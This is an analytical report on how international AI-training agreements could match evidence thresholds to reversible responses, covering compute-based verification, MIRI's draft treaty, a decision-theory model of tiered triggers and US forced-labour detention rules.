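# Matching evidence thresholds to reversible responses in international AI agreements

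## Ambiguous evidence and the responses open to states

An international agreement on AI training would be a treaty or looser pact between governments that limits how powerful an AI system its parties may build, or sets conditions on building one. No such agreement is in force, but researchers have worked out in some detail what one might contain and how its parties could check each other's compliance. Many of them fear that advanced AI will help terrorists obtain weapons of mass destruction, or that people will lose control of it, and they doubt that any government would limit its own AI development while a rival continued. The parties would also need rules for cases, likely to be common, in which evidence suggests that one of them is cheating but does not prove it.

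### Why proposals regulate chips and computation

Training sets an AI model's internal numbers by running the model over large amounts of data. It takes algorithms, data and computing power, known as compute. Harack, Trager and colleagues argue in *Verification for International AI Governance* that compute is the easiest of these to control, because chips are physical objects while data and algorithms are information. The supply chain for advanced chips is also narrow, so Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, would rather track chips from the factory onwards than search for secret data centres. They wrote for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which holds that building powerful AI under current conditions would most likely kill everyone. In November 2025, MIRI's Technical Governance Team published a full example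 agreement (the MIRI draft).

The usual rule in such proposals is a FLOP limit, a cap on the total number of arithmetic operations that anyone may use to train one model. (A FLOP is a floating-point operation, such as one multiplication.) The total for a training run is a product:

operations = number of chips × peak operations per second per chip × share of that peak achieved × seconds of running

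Ten thousand chips, each running at 40% of a peak of 10^15 operations per second, together perform 4 × 10^18 operations per second. They would reach a limit of 10^26 operations after 2.5 × 10^7 seconds, or about 289 days.

The rule counts operations because larger training runs have tended to produce more capable models, but MIRI's *Summary* of Scher and Thiergart's work describes compute as only a "useful, though imperfect, proxy" for capability. Better algorithms get more out of the same number of operations, so a fixed limit grows more permissive with time. Some capability also comes from further training after the main run, or from letting a finished model compute for longer, and Scher and Thiergart accept that future rules may have to cover both. Verification can show whether a model stayed under the permitted number of operations, but not whether that number has much to do with the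 danger, a distinction Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) draw in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organisation RAND.

### How states would check compliance

Checking starts with declarations, in which each party registers its data centres and their chips and keeps a log of the jobs those chips run. A declared facility is a registered data centre that is open to monitoring, and undeclared capacity means chips that a party keeps outside monitoring. Baker and colleagues similarly divide verification into confirming that declared chips did what their owners reported and confirming that nobody is hiding other chips.

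For declared chips, the main method is compute accounting. A facility with 10,000 chips has 7.2 million chip-hours available in a 30-day month. Verifiers confirm as many of the logged jobs as they can, subtract those hours from the total, and check whether the remaining hours would be enough for a prohibited run. If they confirm 96%, the other 288,000 chip-hours amount to about 4 × 10^23 operations on the figures above, or 1/240 of the 10^26 limit. Fifty such facilities pooling five months of unexplained hours would exceed it. Scher and Thiergart expect a state that cheats to spread its training over many sites in roughly this way, so they think even fairly small data centres may need monitoring.

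The evidence that feeds this accounting comes from several places:

- Inspectors visit sites, count chips, look for tampering and install cameras.
- Power meters and network taps record how much electricity the chips draw and how much data passes between them. Large-scale training needs heavy traffic between chips.
- Sales and shipping records show where chips went. Some chips could also confirm their rough location by exchanging timed signals with servers in known places.
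- Verifiers re-run a sample of the logged jobs on hardware that both sides trust.
- Whistleblowers and interviews with staff can expose a violation that no instrument picks up.
- Intelligence agencies collect satellite images, intercepted messages and reports from agents, and need nobody's consent to do so.

Much of this equipment does not exist yet. Harack and colleagues judge that states could not verify rules on data-centre computation today but could after five years of serious effort. Baker and colleagues think a determined state could probably evade the chip-based and sensor-based methods until further research improves them, whereas whistleblower programmes and interviews need little preparation. An agreement signed soon would therefore rely on inspectors, informants and spies. Third parties find intelligence hard to verify, so a state that acts on it may be unable to show others why.

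### Three signals and two stories for each

Suppose a declared facility draws 15% more electricity for three weeks than its logged jobs should need. The cause could be a heatwave straining the cooling system, an inefficient program, or a second job that the operators left out of the log. To tell these apart, verifiers must know how much power the logged jobs should use, and Baker and colleagues list estimating this as an open research problem. Scher and Thiergart doubt that power readings alone would identify jobs reliably when a state is trying to deceive verifiers. They are more hopeful if verifiers get temporary access to the code and can learn the power patterns of known jobs.

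Suppose a manufacturer's books show 5,000 chips sold to a buyer in a member state, but the register does not list them. A clerk may have entered them under the wrong site, the crates may be sitting in a customs warehouse, or someone may have taken them to a hidden data centre. On the figures used earlier, 5,000 chips would need about 19 months to reach 10^26 operations, so this consignment alone is a slow threat, but the threat is much more serious if other consignments are also missing. Location checks are of limited help because an attacker who extracts a chip's private key, the secret code used to identify it, can fake its location.

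The third case is a declared workload that does not reproduce. Verifiers repeat a logged training job with the same code and data and get a different model. This can happen without cheating. Computers round numbers, so the sum of a long list depends slightly on the order of addition, which can vary when thousands of chips share the work. These small differences grow over a long run. The operator may also have lost the exact software version. Another possibility is that the log is false and the chips were doing something else. A successful re-run does not prove that the log is true either, because a cheat can design code and data to pass the test. Baker and colleagues count detecting such fakes among the problems still to solve.

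Evidence that is consistent with both compliance and violation can still help verifiers, depending on how often each produces it. In an invented example, five of 1,000 monitored facilities are cheating, and an alarm goes off at 90% of the cheating sites and 2% of the honest ones. About 24 alarms result, some 20 of them false alarms at honest sites, so a facility that sets off the alarm has only about an 18% chance of being in violation. If a second alarm with the same error rates also goes off, the probability rises to about 91%, provided that the two are independent. They may not be, because one electrical fault can both distort the power reading and wipe the job log. Baker and colleagues describe their verification methods as "largely independent", and much of the value of having several methods depends on that being true. Nobody knows the real error rates, since no state has yet run such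 a system against a rival.

### What states can do about it

The possible responses run from a letter to a missile. The table puts them in rough order of severity.

| Response | What happens physically | How the state that acted would undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Questions | Officials ask for an explanation; no chip stops | They accept the answer |
| Inspection | Inspectors enter a site, count chips and examine logs | They leave |
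| Shipment halt | Suppliers or customs officers hold back chips and parts; installed chips keep running | They release the goods |
| Cloud pause | A provider suspends the accounts through which a customer rents distant chips; the machines stay on | It restores the accounts |
| Remote disablement | Features built into or added to the chips stop them from computing; the hardware stays in its racks | It re-enables the chips |
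| Sanctions | Governments block payments, freeze assets or ban trade with named firms | They lift the bans |
| Forfeiture | The accused party surrenders its chips for storage or destruction | They return the chips, if any survive |
| Force | Sabotage, a cyberattack or a military strike damages the site | They cannot; the owner can only rebuild |

The responses in the middle rows affect different sets of chips. A shipment halt limits future capacity but does not stop a training run already under way on installed chips. A cloud pause works only if the suspect rents its computing from a provider that will obey the order. Remote disablement can stop chips in the suspect's own building without anyone entering it, but only if the chips have the necessary features.

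States already use some of these tools as ordinary trade policy, outside any agreement. The United States restricts exports of advanced chips, and on 16 November 2026 its Commerce Department issued rules restricting remote access to certain advanced chips and servers, according to *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), an article in the Chinese state-run newspaper Global Times.

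A finding is a formal determination, by whatever body an agreement names, that a party broke the rules. A provisional measure is a response that a state takes before any finding and means to lift if the suspicion proves wrong, while a punitive measure penalises an established violation. The same physical step could be either. Holding a shipment for sixty days while inspectors look for 5,000 chips is provisional, but holding it for five years because the chips turned up in a secret data centre is punitive. The distinction is harder to apply when a party refuses to let inspectors in, because the suspicion stays unproven. Baker and colleagues suggest that an agreement could treat the refusal itself as a procedural violation, or presume from it that the party is hiding a real one.

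### Reversing an act and reversing its effects

A state's act is reversible if the state can cancel it and restore the earlier legal and physical position. The act's effects are reversible if, some time after the cancellation, the situation is much the same as if the state had never acted. Most entries in the table are reversible acts, but far fewer clearly have reversible effects.

Chip exports are a current example. The United States restricted China's access to high-end processors and has since allowed licensed sales of one of them, Nvidia's H200. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* quotes the US Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, describing "a paucity of orders" from Chinese buyers, who are trying to build their own supply of chips. The sales are legal again, but customers have largely stayed away. Bessent is an interested party and the buyers may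 have had other reasons, so the example is only illustrative.

A measure can also affect people's plans while it is suspended. China has paused its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, most recently until 27 January 2027. In Voice of America's *China extends suspension period for its ban on export of critical minerals* (2026), Bonnie Glaser of the German Marshall Fund stresses that the restrictions are suspended, not eliminated. American officials meanwhile urge other countries to buy elsewhere.

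A response's severity does not determine how reversible it is. An inspection is among the mildest responses in the table, but the information inspectors gain cannot be taken back. Forfeiture is harsh, but a state that has only stored the chips can return them. The accused party's gains can also be irreversible. Once it has trained a prohibited model, it can copy the files, and switching off its chips afterwards does not remove them. The response window is the time left to answer a secret violation before the violator's gain becomes irreversible.

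### The question and three answers

The evidentiary threshold for each of these steps is how strong the evidence must be before a state may take it. There are three main ways to set this threshold.

Tiered triggers set a lower threshold for milder, reversible responses and a higher one for severe responses. When the 5,000 chips go missing, other parties may halt further shipments at once while inspectors search, but may impose sanctions and forfeiture only after a finding. States therefore don't have to choose between ignoring the evidence and punishing on the basis of it.

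A stricter design allows no measure before a finding. Officials may ask questions and inspectors may visit, but deliveries continue until the responsible body has ruled. This protects a party whose clerk made a mistake, though it also gives a guilty party more time.

The remaining design requires no accusation. Chips would run on an offline licence, a time-limited or use-limited permission stored on the chip, and would stop working if the licence was not renewed. A party would have to keep showing that it complied, and the missing chips, if they carried such licences, would stop working wherever they were. Ambiguous evidence would then count against the chips' owner, whereas it counts in the owner's favour under a rule that requires a finding first.

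Every design faces the same practical problems. The parties may be unable to undo their responses. A government might use weak evidence as a pretext to hobble a competitor, and the target of a measure meant to be temporary might see it as an attack. A party could also complete a breakout, a rapid move from compliance to a prohibited capability, before anyone responds.

### Where diplomacy stands

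Governments are a long way from choosing among these designs. The United States and China, whose agreement any serious limit would need, have begun to talk about AI but not about caps on training. They held their first AI dialogue in September 2026 as part of their trade consultations, the Chinese commerce ministry confirmed (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). At a summit in Washington later that month, they agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. The White House named the talks the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", after President Trump's preferred term for AI. Both governments' statements describe an exchange of views on risks and benefits (ChinaTechNews, *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) notes that the summit closed without a formal AI agreement.

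Even the incident channel needs a threshold. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, said in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that both governments would first have to make their own companies report serious incidents, then agree on when an incident is grave enough to tell the other side. Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thought September's modest results might already be close to the most the relationship can bear.

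The two presidents met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made using AI. No written statement from the talks includes that understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*, and neither government has explained how anyone would monitor it. Trump has also said he opposes "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

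The US and Chinese governments set the next round of their AI dialogue for 27 November, according to the Taiwanese news site UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*. It is unclear whether that round took place. Bessent had earlier said the dialogue was meant to share testing methods and create a direct alert line for serious incidents, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The dialogue is part of the trade consultations, so their failure could disrupt it, and the current trade truce expires on 10 January 2027.

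In early December, members of Congress were trying to use the annual defence bill to require location tracking on exported advanced chips and limit Chinese firms' use of restricted chips through the cloud, according to *美国会换届在即 中国拟加强与两党议员接触*, a report in the Singaporean newspaper Lianhe Zaobao. If they succeed, the United States will have some of the chip records and cloud controls that an agreement would call for, but no rule shared with China about how much evidence justifies using them.

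## What one draft agreement says about acting on suspicion

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) presents MIRI's draft agreement, which has fifteen articles, many of them giving someone the power to stop an activity. The agreement is meant to keep anyone from building AI that is substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks until people can do so safely, which might take decades. Scher and colleagues offer the draft as an illustration. They call many of its numbers guesses, leave much of the detail to unwritten annexes, and expect governments to negotiate the text themselves.

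The draft agreement's main rule is much stricter than the 10^26 limit in the earlier examples. Parties would ban any training run above 10^24 operations, about a quarter of what the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 is thought to have needed. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 would require approval and monitoring. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, which together cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility.

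Two bodies would run the agreement. The Coalition Technical Body (CTB), headed by a Director-General, would track chips, coordinate monitoring and receive reports. An Executive Council above it would appoint the Director-General, approve inspections of suspected sites and rule on disputes. The Council's initial members would be the United States and China.

### Thresholds and responses

The table lists the provisions that tie a response to some level of evidence or doubt. In the draft, "Protective Actions" means forcible measures.

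| Article | Evidence needed | Who decides | Response | Reversible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| III(4) | Waiting would pose a security risk | Director-General for 30 days, then the Council | New limits on training, cluster size or research | Yes; the change lapses unless the Council approves it |
| IV(2)(b) | None | The US or the Chinese inspector on site | A run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations does not start | Yes, apart from the delay |
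| IV(2)(e) | "Worrisome" capabilities or behaviour in a monitored run | CTB | Pause of that run or a whole class of runs | Yes, once the CTB considers it safe |
| IV(2)(g) | Discovery of a run above the limits | The party that discovers it | That party halts the run and reports it | Only with CTB approval |
| VI(2) | Monitors cannot track a factory's AI chips | CTB | The factory stops making them | Yes, apart from the lost output |
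| VII(1)(d) | Nobody can verify compliance | Council | Remote disablement | Depends on the mechanism, which the drafters leave open |
| VII(3) | Verification cannot give "sufficient assurance" | CTB | Operators power the chips off and inspectors confirm that they stay off | Yes |
| X(3) | "Credible information" about dangerous AI activities | Council, by consensus | Inspection of the suspected site, with access within 24 hours | Inspectors leave but keep what they learned |
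| XI(1) | A concern | Any party | Formal question; the other party acknowledges it within 36 hours and clarifies within 5 days | Yes |
| XI(3) | A finding that a party broke the agreement | Council | Extra monitoring or restrictions, surrender of hardware, a call for sanctions, a recommendation of Protective Actions | Mostly; surrendered chips only if they survive |
| XII(2) | "Credible evidence" of activities aimed at superintelligence | Any single party | Protective Actions, including cyberattack, seizure of chips and military strikes | Seizure yes, destruction no |
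| XV(3) | Notice that a party is withdrawing | CTB and Council members supervise | The leaving party hands over its clusters or makes them permanently inoperable | Only if the chips survive |

Under the power-off rule in Article VII, the CTB needs no evidence that anyone has cheated. If its methods cannot show what the chips are doing at the earlier facility with the unexplained extra 15% of power use, the operator has to switch them off, even if the extra use has an innocent cause. This step is mild and easy to reverse, so a low threshold for it fits the tiered principle, although it also resembles the designs in which permission lapses by default. Honest operators could lose the use of their chips because the CTB's instruments are poor, and this could happen often in the early years. Scher and colleagues think current chips probably have security flaws that would let owners get round remote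 monitoring, so operators would have to host inspectors continuously or leave the chips off until the technology improves.

The power to pause a training run is even looser. The draft does not define "worrisome", and the CTB could pause a whole class of runs because of what it saw in one, which would stop developers whom nobody suspects. A pause also has no time limit. Of the responses in the table, only the Director-General's emergency changes expire without a further decision, after 30 days.

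The draft agreement sets no evidence threshold for halting shipments to a suspect. The CTB could still halt them, because parties must give 14 days' notice of any chip transfer and wait for its approval. Transfers between parties carry a presumption of approval, and the draft does not specify what evidence would overcome it. In the case of the 5,000 missing chips, the CTB would have no guidance on whether a gap in the register justified withholding the next shipment.

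### Force without a finding

The draft largely follows the logic of tiered triggers. A concern alone justifies a question, a lack of assurance justifies switching chips off, and credible information justifies an inspection. Forfeiture and collective sanctions require a finding. Article XII departs from this order by letting any single party take Protective Actions on "credible evidence" that a state or other actor is carrying out, or is about to carry out, activities aimed at superintelligence in breach of the agreement. The agreement would therefore allow one party to bomb a suspected violator's data centre before the Council had made the finding it needs to call for sanctions.

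The draft treats sanctions inconsistently. Article XII lists trade restrictions, economic sanctions, asset restrictions and visa bans among the steps that should normally come before Protective Actions. A state working through that list would impose its own sanctions before any finding. The finding requirement therefore limits only the sanctions that the Council calls for as a body.

As worded, the thresholds for an inspection and an airstrike differ in what the evidence must be about, not in how strong it must be. Evidence for an inspection can concern any dangerous AI activity, including early steps such as hiding chips, whereas evidence for Protective Actions such as an airstrike must concern activities aimed at building or deploying superintelligence. The draft defines neither "credible information" nor "credible evidence". It also uses "credible information" for what a whistleblower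 supplies, so one informant's account might be enough for an inspection.

Article II makes that aim easier to establish. Its second paragraph says that development that the CTB has not authorised and that breaks the Article IV limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". An accuser therefore needs credible evidence of an illegal run, but not of its purpose. The presumption would cover, for example, a company that trained a weather-forecasting model with 2 × 10^24 operations without applying for one of the exemptions that the CTB can grant. The draft provides no procedure for rebutting the presumption.

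The presumption does not apply to every violation. Five thousand missing chips would breach the rule that clusters must be in declared facilities, but they would not alone show that anyone had trained a model above the limit. A state that wanted to use force over them would need more evidence, such as an intercepted message about a training run. That state would judge how much more it needed, since no other body has to agree beforehand that its evidence is credible.

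### The safeguards

Under the draft agreement, a Protective Action must be necessary and proportionate, and states should use it as a last resort. The acting state must try to limit harm to civilians and may not use the action as a pretext for taking territory or changing a government. It must also publish a statement explaining the action's purpose, naming the targeted activities and assets, and committing to stop once stated conditions are met. The Council reviews every action afterwards. If it finds that one was unnecessary, disproportionate or badly targeted, it can respond with the same measures it could use against any other violator. Any party can also complain of misuse through the dispute procedure in Article XI, which has 36-hour and 5-day deadlines.

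The last-resort rule requires parties to try other approaches first, with a wide exception for "emergencies and time-sensitive situations". The drafters justify the whole article by the scale and speed of the threat, so a government could call almost any suspected training run time-sensitive. MIRI's short summary of the agreement is stricter, allowing force only in emergencies or after parties have exhausted the alternatives. If negotiators ever took up the draft, the summary's wording would be the safer starting point.

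The public statement is also a weaker safeguard than it could be, because the acting state must explain its purpose and targets but does not have to publish its evidence, and it may delay the statement until "security permits". If the evidence were secret intelligence, other parties would have to judge the strike by the state's own account of its motives. The later review could examine the evidence if the state shared it, but the chips might already have been destroyed.

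### Why the drafters accept a lower threshold for force

Scher and colleagues' main reason is speed. They modelled the dispute procedure on the Chemical Weapons Convention, which gives a party up to ten days to answer a request for clarification. They cut this to five days and think even that may be too long. They hope that deadlines measured in hours and days will be short enough for parties to wait for a ruling before they use force.

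However, the deadlines apply to the accused party's replies, and no article sets a deadline for the Council's ruling. A state that followed the procedure could receive clarification on the fifth day and then wait indefinitely for a finding.

The drafters estimate that the time available depends heavily on the number of chips, assuming low-precision arithmetic and chips running at half their peak speed.

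| H100-equivalent chips | Time to reach the 10^24 limit |
|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days |
| 1,000 | 12 days |
| 100 | 117 days |
| 16 | 2 years |

If the accused party gets five days to explain a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, about a week remains to act before the cluster passes the limit. A cluster of 10,000 chips would pass it before the party had acknowledged the question. The drafters chose a limit of 10^24 because it is below the level at which they expect models to be dangerous with current algorithms, so a violator would have to keep training past it to create a dangerous model. On the same assumptions, 10,000 chips would need about four months to reach 10^26. The drafters also think intelligence agencies could probably find sites of around 10,000 chips, which makes a secret run at the fast end of the table less likely. The case for acting before any ruling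 is therefore strongest when the suspected cluster is large or when better algorithms have made the limit too high.

The drafters also argue that no agreement can stop a government from doing what it considers necessary for its own security, and they cite the Israeli and American airstrikes on Iran's nuclear facilities in June 2025. They acknowledge that a treaty could leave force unmentioned, as similar agreements often do. They prefer to spell it out so that potential violators know what to expect and so that the treaty can set conditions on the use of force.

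This is a reasonable argument for regulating force in the text, but it does not explain why a strike should require less evidence than collective sanctions. Article XII also does more than acknowledge what states would do. Parties promise not to treat a "measured" Protective Action as a provocation or to retaliate for it, so a state acting on credible evidence alone would receive legal protection it would lack without the agreement. The agreement could have made that protection depend on an outside check, such as a technical assessment by the CTB, while still leaving states free to act without one at their own risk.

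### When the suspect has a veto

If the agreement required a finding before any use of force, a single Council member could probably block that finding. Under Article III, all "proactive" Council decisions need consensus, and a proposal without consensus fails. The draft does not define "proactive", but MIRI describes the Council as working by unanimous consensus, and a ruling that a party broke the agreement would presumably count as proactive. Each Council member can also veto the CTB's decisions. No provision makes a member step aside when it is under suspicion.

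Suppose American officials receive credible information about a hidden cluster in China. China would have to consent to a challenge inspection and approve the inspectors. A finding would require China to vote against itself, so the collective sanctions and forfeiture that depend on a finding would never come. If the suspicious chips were in a declared facility, the CTB could order the operator to power them off, but China could veto the order. The Council would decide on remote disablement, and China could block that too. The United States could block the same steps if the suspicion were about American chips.

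Either country could still withhold permissions the other needs. An American inspector could refuse to approve a declared Chinese run between 10^22 and 10^24 operations without giving a reason. Sales of chipmaking equipment need the consent of the whole Council, and because members can veto CTB decisions, the United States could apparently also overturn the CTB's approval of a chip shipment to China. These powers would let each side slow the growth of the other's computing capacity without evidence, but they would not stop a secret run on chips already installed. Against such a run, the accuser would have Protective Actions and its own sanctions. MIRI presents the agreement as a way to avert military conflict by supplying workable alternatives to force, but when the suspect is a founding member, the alternatives that could reach its installed chips depend on its consent.

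The veto would also protect an accuser. The Council's review of a Protective Action follows the same voting rules, so a founding member that had bombed another country's data centre could block a ruling that the strike was unjustified. For other parties, the thresholds in the table would work more or less as written if the United States and China agreed about the case. A suspect with a close ally on the Council might escape both inspection and sanctions.

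Barring the suspect from voting would not solve the problem in a two-member Council, since the accuser would decide alone. A larger Council could solve it. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a different version of the text on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, has a 15-member Council made up of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten elected members. A majority can approve an inspection or find a violation, so one suspect could not block either. This version also allows a single state to use force on credible evidence, so the mismatch with sanctions remains. But a state with a good case could get an inspection first, which would weaken any claim that force was its last resort.

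It is unclear whether the two governments would accept being outvoted. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues chose a small Council because the two countries lead in AI and because the agreement is easiest to adapt when few parties have to consent. This works well for updating a FLOP limit that both want to change. To settle suspicions between the two, the drafters rely on each country to run its own verification, with the CTB passing everything it receives to both. American and Chinese officials would then have the same declarations, monitoring data and inspection reports, but no third party would have the authority to decide what the evidence showed.

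## The case for tiered triggers

A government with ambiguous evidence risks either acting against a party that has done nothing wrong or leaving a real violation unanswered. If every response has the same evidentiary threshold, the government must weigh these risks the same way whether it is holding back a crate of chips or freezing a country's assets. Tiered triggers let it weigh them differently for each response, and simple decision theory gives a rough idea of where each threshold should be.

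### How much evidence a measure needs

Let p be the probability that a party is in violation, given everything the other parties know. Three other quantities matter:

- C is the cost of taking the measure against a party that turns out to be innocent, including the cost to that party.
- L is the loss from a real violation that nobody answers.
- r is the share of L that the measure averts.

If the other parties do nothing, the expected loss is pL. If they take the measure, they cause the cost C when the party is innocent, and when it is guilty they still suffer the part of L that the measure fails to avert:

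expected loss from acting = (1 − p) × C + p × (1 − r) × L

Acting is better when this total is below pL. Subtracting p(1 − r)L from both sides leaves (1 − p)C < prL, and rearranging gives the threshold:

act when p > C / (C + rL)

The condition is that the odds of guilt, p/(1 − p), must exceed C/(rL), the ratio of the harm the measure does to an innocent party to the harm it prevents when the party is guilty. The eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone held that it is better for ten guilty people to escape than for one innocent person to suffer. Treated as a ratio of harms, ten to one puts the threshold for p at about 91%.

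A mild measure that averts almost no harm can require as much evidence as a harsh one, because the threshold depends on effectiveness as well as mildness. If C is 1, L is 100 and r is 0.01, the threshold is 50%. The case for acting early on weak evidence therefore assumes that early measures avert some harm, and how much they avert depends on how quickly the violation is progressing.

### An illustration

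The figures below are invented. They set L at 100 and express every other cost on the same scale.

| Response | C | r | Threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shipment halt | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8% |
| Disabling a cluster | 10 | 0.5 | 16.7% |
| Sanctions | 60 | 0.6 | 50% |

The buyer's installed chips keep running during a halt in deliveries, so a halt does little harm as long as the suppliers can make up for the delay. Disabling a cluster idles expensive equipment. Sanctions hurt many firms that had nothing to do with the suspected violation and may provoke retaliation.

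Suppose 1% of facilities are in violation, and an alarm goes off at 90% of those and 5% of the others. Among 10,000 facilities, the alarm would go off at 90 of the 100 in violation and 495 of the 9,900 others. A facility where the alarm goes off therefore has a 90/585, or about 15%, chance of being in violation. That probability meets the table's threshold for a shipment halt but not for any other response.

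An agreement with one threshold would handle this case badly. With a 50% threshold, states would have to ignore an alarm that raised the probability of a violation fifteenfold, and with a 5% threshold, they could sanction a party that was 85% likely to be innocent.

The thresholds in the table come from comparing each measure with doing nothing, but a government will usually choose between several measures. Moving from a halt to disablement adds 9 to the loss from a mistake and averts a further 30 if the party is guilty, so it is worthwhile only when the probability of guilt is above 9/(9 + 30), or 23%. Moving from disablement to sanctions adds 50 to the loss from a mistake and averts only another 10, so that threshold is 83%. The next table gives the expected loss from each choice as the evidence accumulates. It assumes that states take one measure at a time, although in practice they would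 probably keep the halt in place while they disabled the cluster.

| Evidence | p | Do nothing | Shipment halt | Disable the cluster | Sanctions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No alarm | 1% | 1.0 | 1.8 | 10.4 | 59.8 |
| One alarm | 15% | 15.4 | 13.2 | 16.2 | 56.9 |
| Two independent alarms | 77% | 76.6 | 61.5 | 40.6 | 44.7 |
| A finding that is right 95% of the time | 95% | 95.0 | 76.1 | 48.0 | 41.0 |

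The best choice moves one column to the right with each row. After two alarms, sanctions would be better than doing nothing but worse than disabling the cluster. They become the best choice only when the evidence is about as strong as a careful finding would provide. On these numbers, tiered triggers follow from the arithmetic without any separate appeal to fairness.

These results are sensitive to small changes in the error rates, though. One alarm gives a probability of 15.4%, just short of the 16.7% at which disabling the cluster beats doing nothing. If the alarm went off at 4.5% of honest facilities instead of 5%, the probability would rise to 16.8%, above that threshold. Nobody will know error rates to half a percentage point in the early years of an agreement, so negotiators could not sensibly write percentages into the text. They could use the formula to rank the measures, then attach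 each one to a kind of evidence that officials can recognise. For example, one unexplained discrepancy might justify a halt, and two discrepancies from independent sources might justify disablement.

### Disagreements about the inputs

The formula counts C only when the party is innocent. But some measures do harm even when the party is guilty. Sanctions, for instance, also hurt the country that imposes them. If C applies whether or not the party is guilty, the condition becomes p > C/(rL), and the three thresholds become 5%, 20% and 100%. The first two hardly change, but sanctions would never be worth imposing just for the harm they avert in the case at hand. They would have to be justified by deterring other violations, which the calculation leaves out.

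A larger disagreement concerns L. Many who want an agreement fear that a violation could lead to human extinction. If L is 10,000 instead of 100, the threshold falls to 0.05% for a halt, 0.2% for disablement and about 1% for sanctions. Because 1% of facilities cheat in the example, sanctions against every party would then be justified before any alarm went off. This may help explain why the MIRI draft, whose authors hold that fear, allows a single state to use force on "credible evidence" alone.

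A very large L should not decide the calculation by itself, for two reasons. First, L should measure only the danger that the suspected violation adds, which is usually far less than the whole catastrophe. If the 5,000 missing chips raised the chance of a loss of 10,000 by one percentage point, L would be 100. Second, C can also be very large. Sanctions or a strike against an innocent nuclear power might start a war or end the agreement, and either could bring back the danger that the agreement was meant to prevent. A party that is nearly certain of disaster will still set lower thresholds than a sceptical one, so two governments can agree on the formula and the evidence but disagree about whether to act.

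They may also disagree about whose costs to count. Most of C falls on the accused, so a government that ignored the other side's losses would treat almost any suspicion as sufficient. This creates a risk of misuse, which is a reason to settle the thresholds before anyone knows who the first suspect will be.

### Why a measure should expire

A buyer can absorb a two-week delay more easily than a two-year one. During a long halt, data centres stand half empty, customers sign with competitors, and the government concerned starts to treat the halt as permanent. If the cost of the halt, C, grows from 1 to 10 while r stays at 0.2, the probability needed to justify it rises from 4.8% to 33%. On these figures, an alarm with a 15% probability justifies the halt at the start but no longer does once C reaches about 3.6.

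This argument needs care, because a long halt may also avert more harm than a short one. If r grew as fast as C, the threshold would not change. Past costs cannot be recovered, so a government deciding whether to extend a halt should compare the next month's cost with its benefit. The argument for expiry is therefore strongest when each further month does more damage than the last, or when the halt has already delivered most of its benefit.

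The evidence should also change while the halt is in place. Suppose inspectors visit the site and report a violation in 80% of cases where one exists and in 5% where none does. If one alarm has put the probability of a violation at 15%, a positive inspection raises it to 74%, which is enough to justify disabling the cluster. A negative inspection lowers it to 3.7%, below the threshold for the halt. Either result determines what to do next, so the halt mainly keeps the situation from getting worse while the inspectors work.

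A sensible rule would make each provisional measure lapse on a fixed date unless new evidence met the threshold for a longer or harsher one. This puts the burden on the side that wants to continue the measure. Otherwise, officials would have to decide to lift it, and they would risk blame if the suspicion later proved right. The rule also needs an exception for a suspect that refuses to admit inspectors and waits for the deadline to pass, such as pausing the deadline until the inspectors get in.

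When a measure expires, the evidence behind it should still count. In the example, a party with one alarm and one clean inspection has a 3.7% probability of being in violation, compared with 1% for a party with no history. If another independent alarm went off later, the probability would rise to 41%, enough to disable the cluster at once. A party that cheated and waited out one halt would therefore face a harsher response to its next discrepancy. An honest party would face the same response if its alarms had a common innocent cause, such as a faulty meter, so inspectors would have to look for such a cause before counting a second alarm.

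### Detaining goods on suspicion: US forced-labour rules

The United States already uses two evidence thresholds to block goods at its border. Section 307 of the Tariff Act of 1930 bans the import of anything made wholly or partly with forced labour. US Customs and Border Protection (CBP), which enforces the ban, can rarely inspect a foreign plantation or factory itself, so it often has to act on partial evidence.

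The lower threshold leads to a withhold release order, under which ports detain the goods. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Findings of Commissioner of Customs* requires the head of the agency to order this when the available information "reasonably but not conclusively indicates" that the goods fall under the ban. The higher threshold leads to a formal finding, which the Secretary of Homeland Security must approve and the government must publish. The Department of Homeland Security's 2021 report to Congress, *Forced Labor Enforcement Task Force*, equates the first standard with reasonable suspicion and the second with probable cause. American police need reasonable suspicion to stop someone briefly and probable cause to make an arrest.

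| | Withhold release order | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | Reasonable suspicion | Probable cause |
| Who approves it | Commissioner of CBP or a delegate | CBP, with the Secretary of Homeland Security |
| Time from the start of an investigation | About 90 to 180 days | About 180 to 365 days |
| Effect on the goods | Detention | Seizure and forfeiture |
| What the importer can do | Prove the goods admissible, or send them elsewhere | Prove that no forced labour went into them |

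The pairing follows the logic of tiered triggers. DHS notes that reasonableness is among the lowest burdens of proof in American law, and justifies using it here because an order leads only to detention and gives the importer a chance to answer. An importer whose goods are detained has three months from the date of import to respond. *Proof of admissibility*, in the government's online regulations (eCFR), requires a certificate of origin signed by the foreign seller and a detailed statement of the efforts made to trace the goods and the labour behind them. If the Commissioner accepts these, the port releases the shipment. The importer can also ship the goods to another country at any time before seizure.

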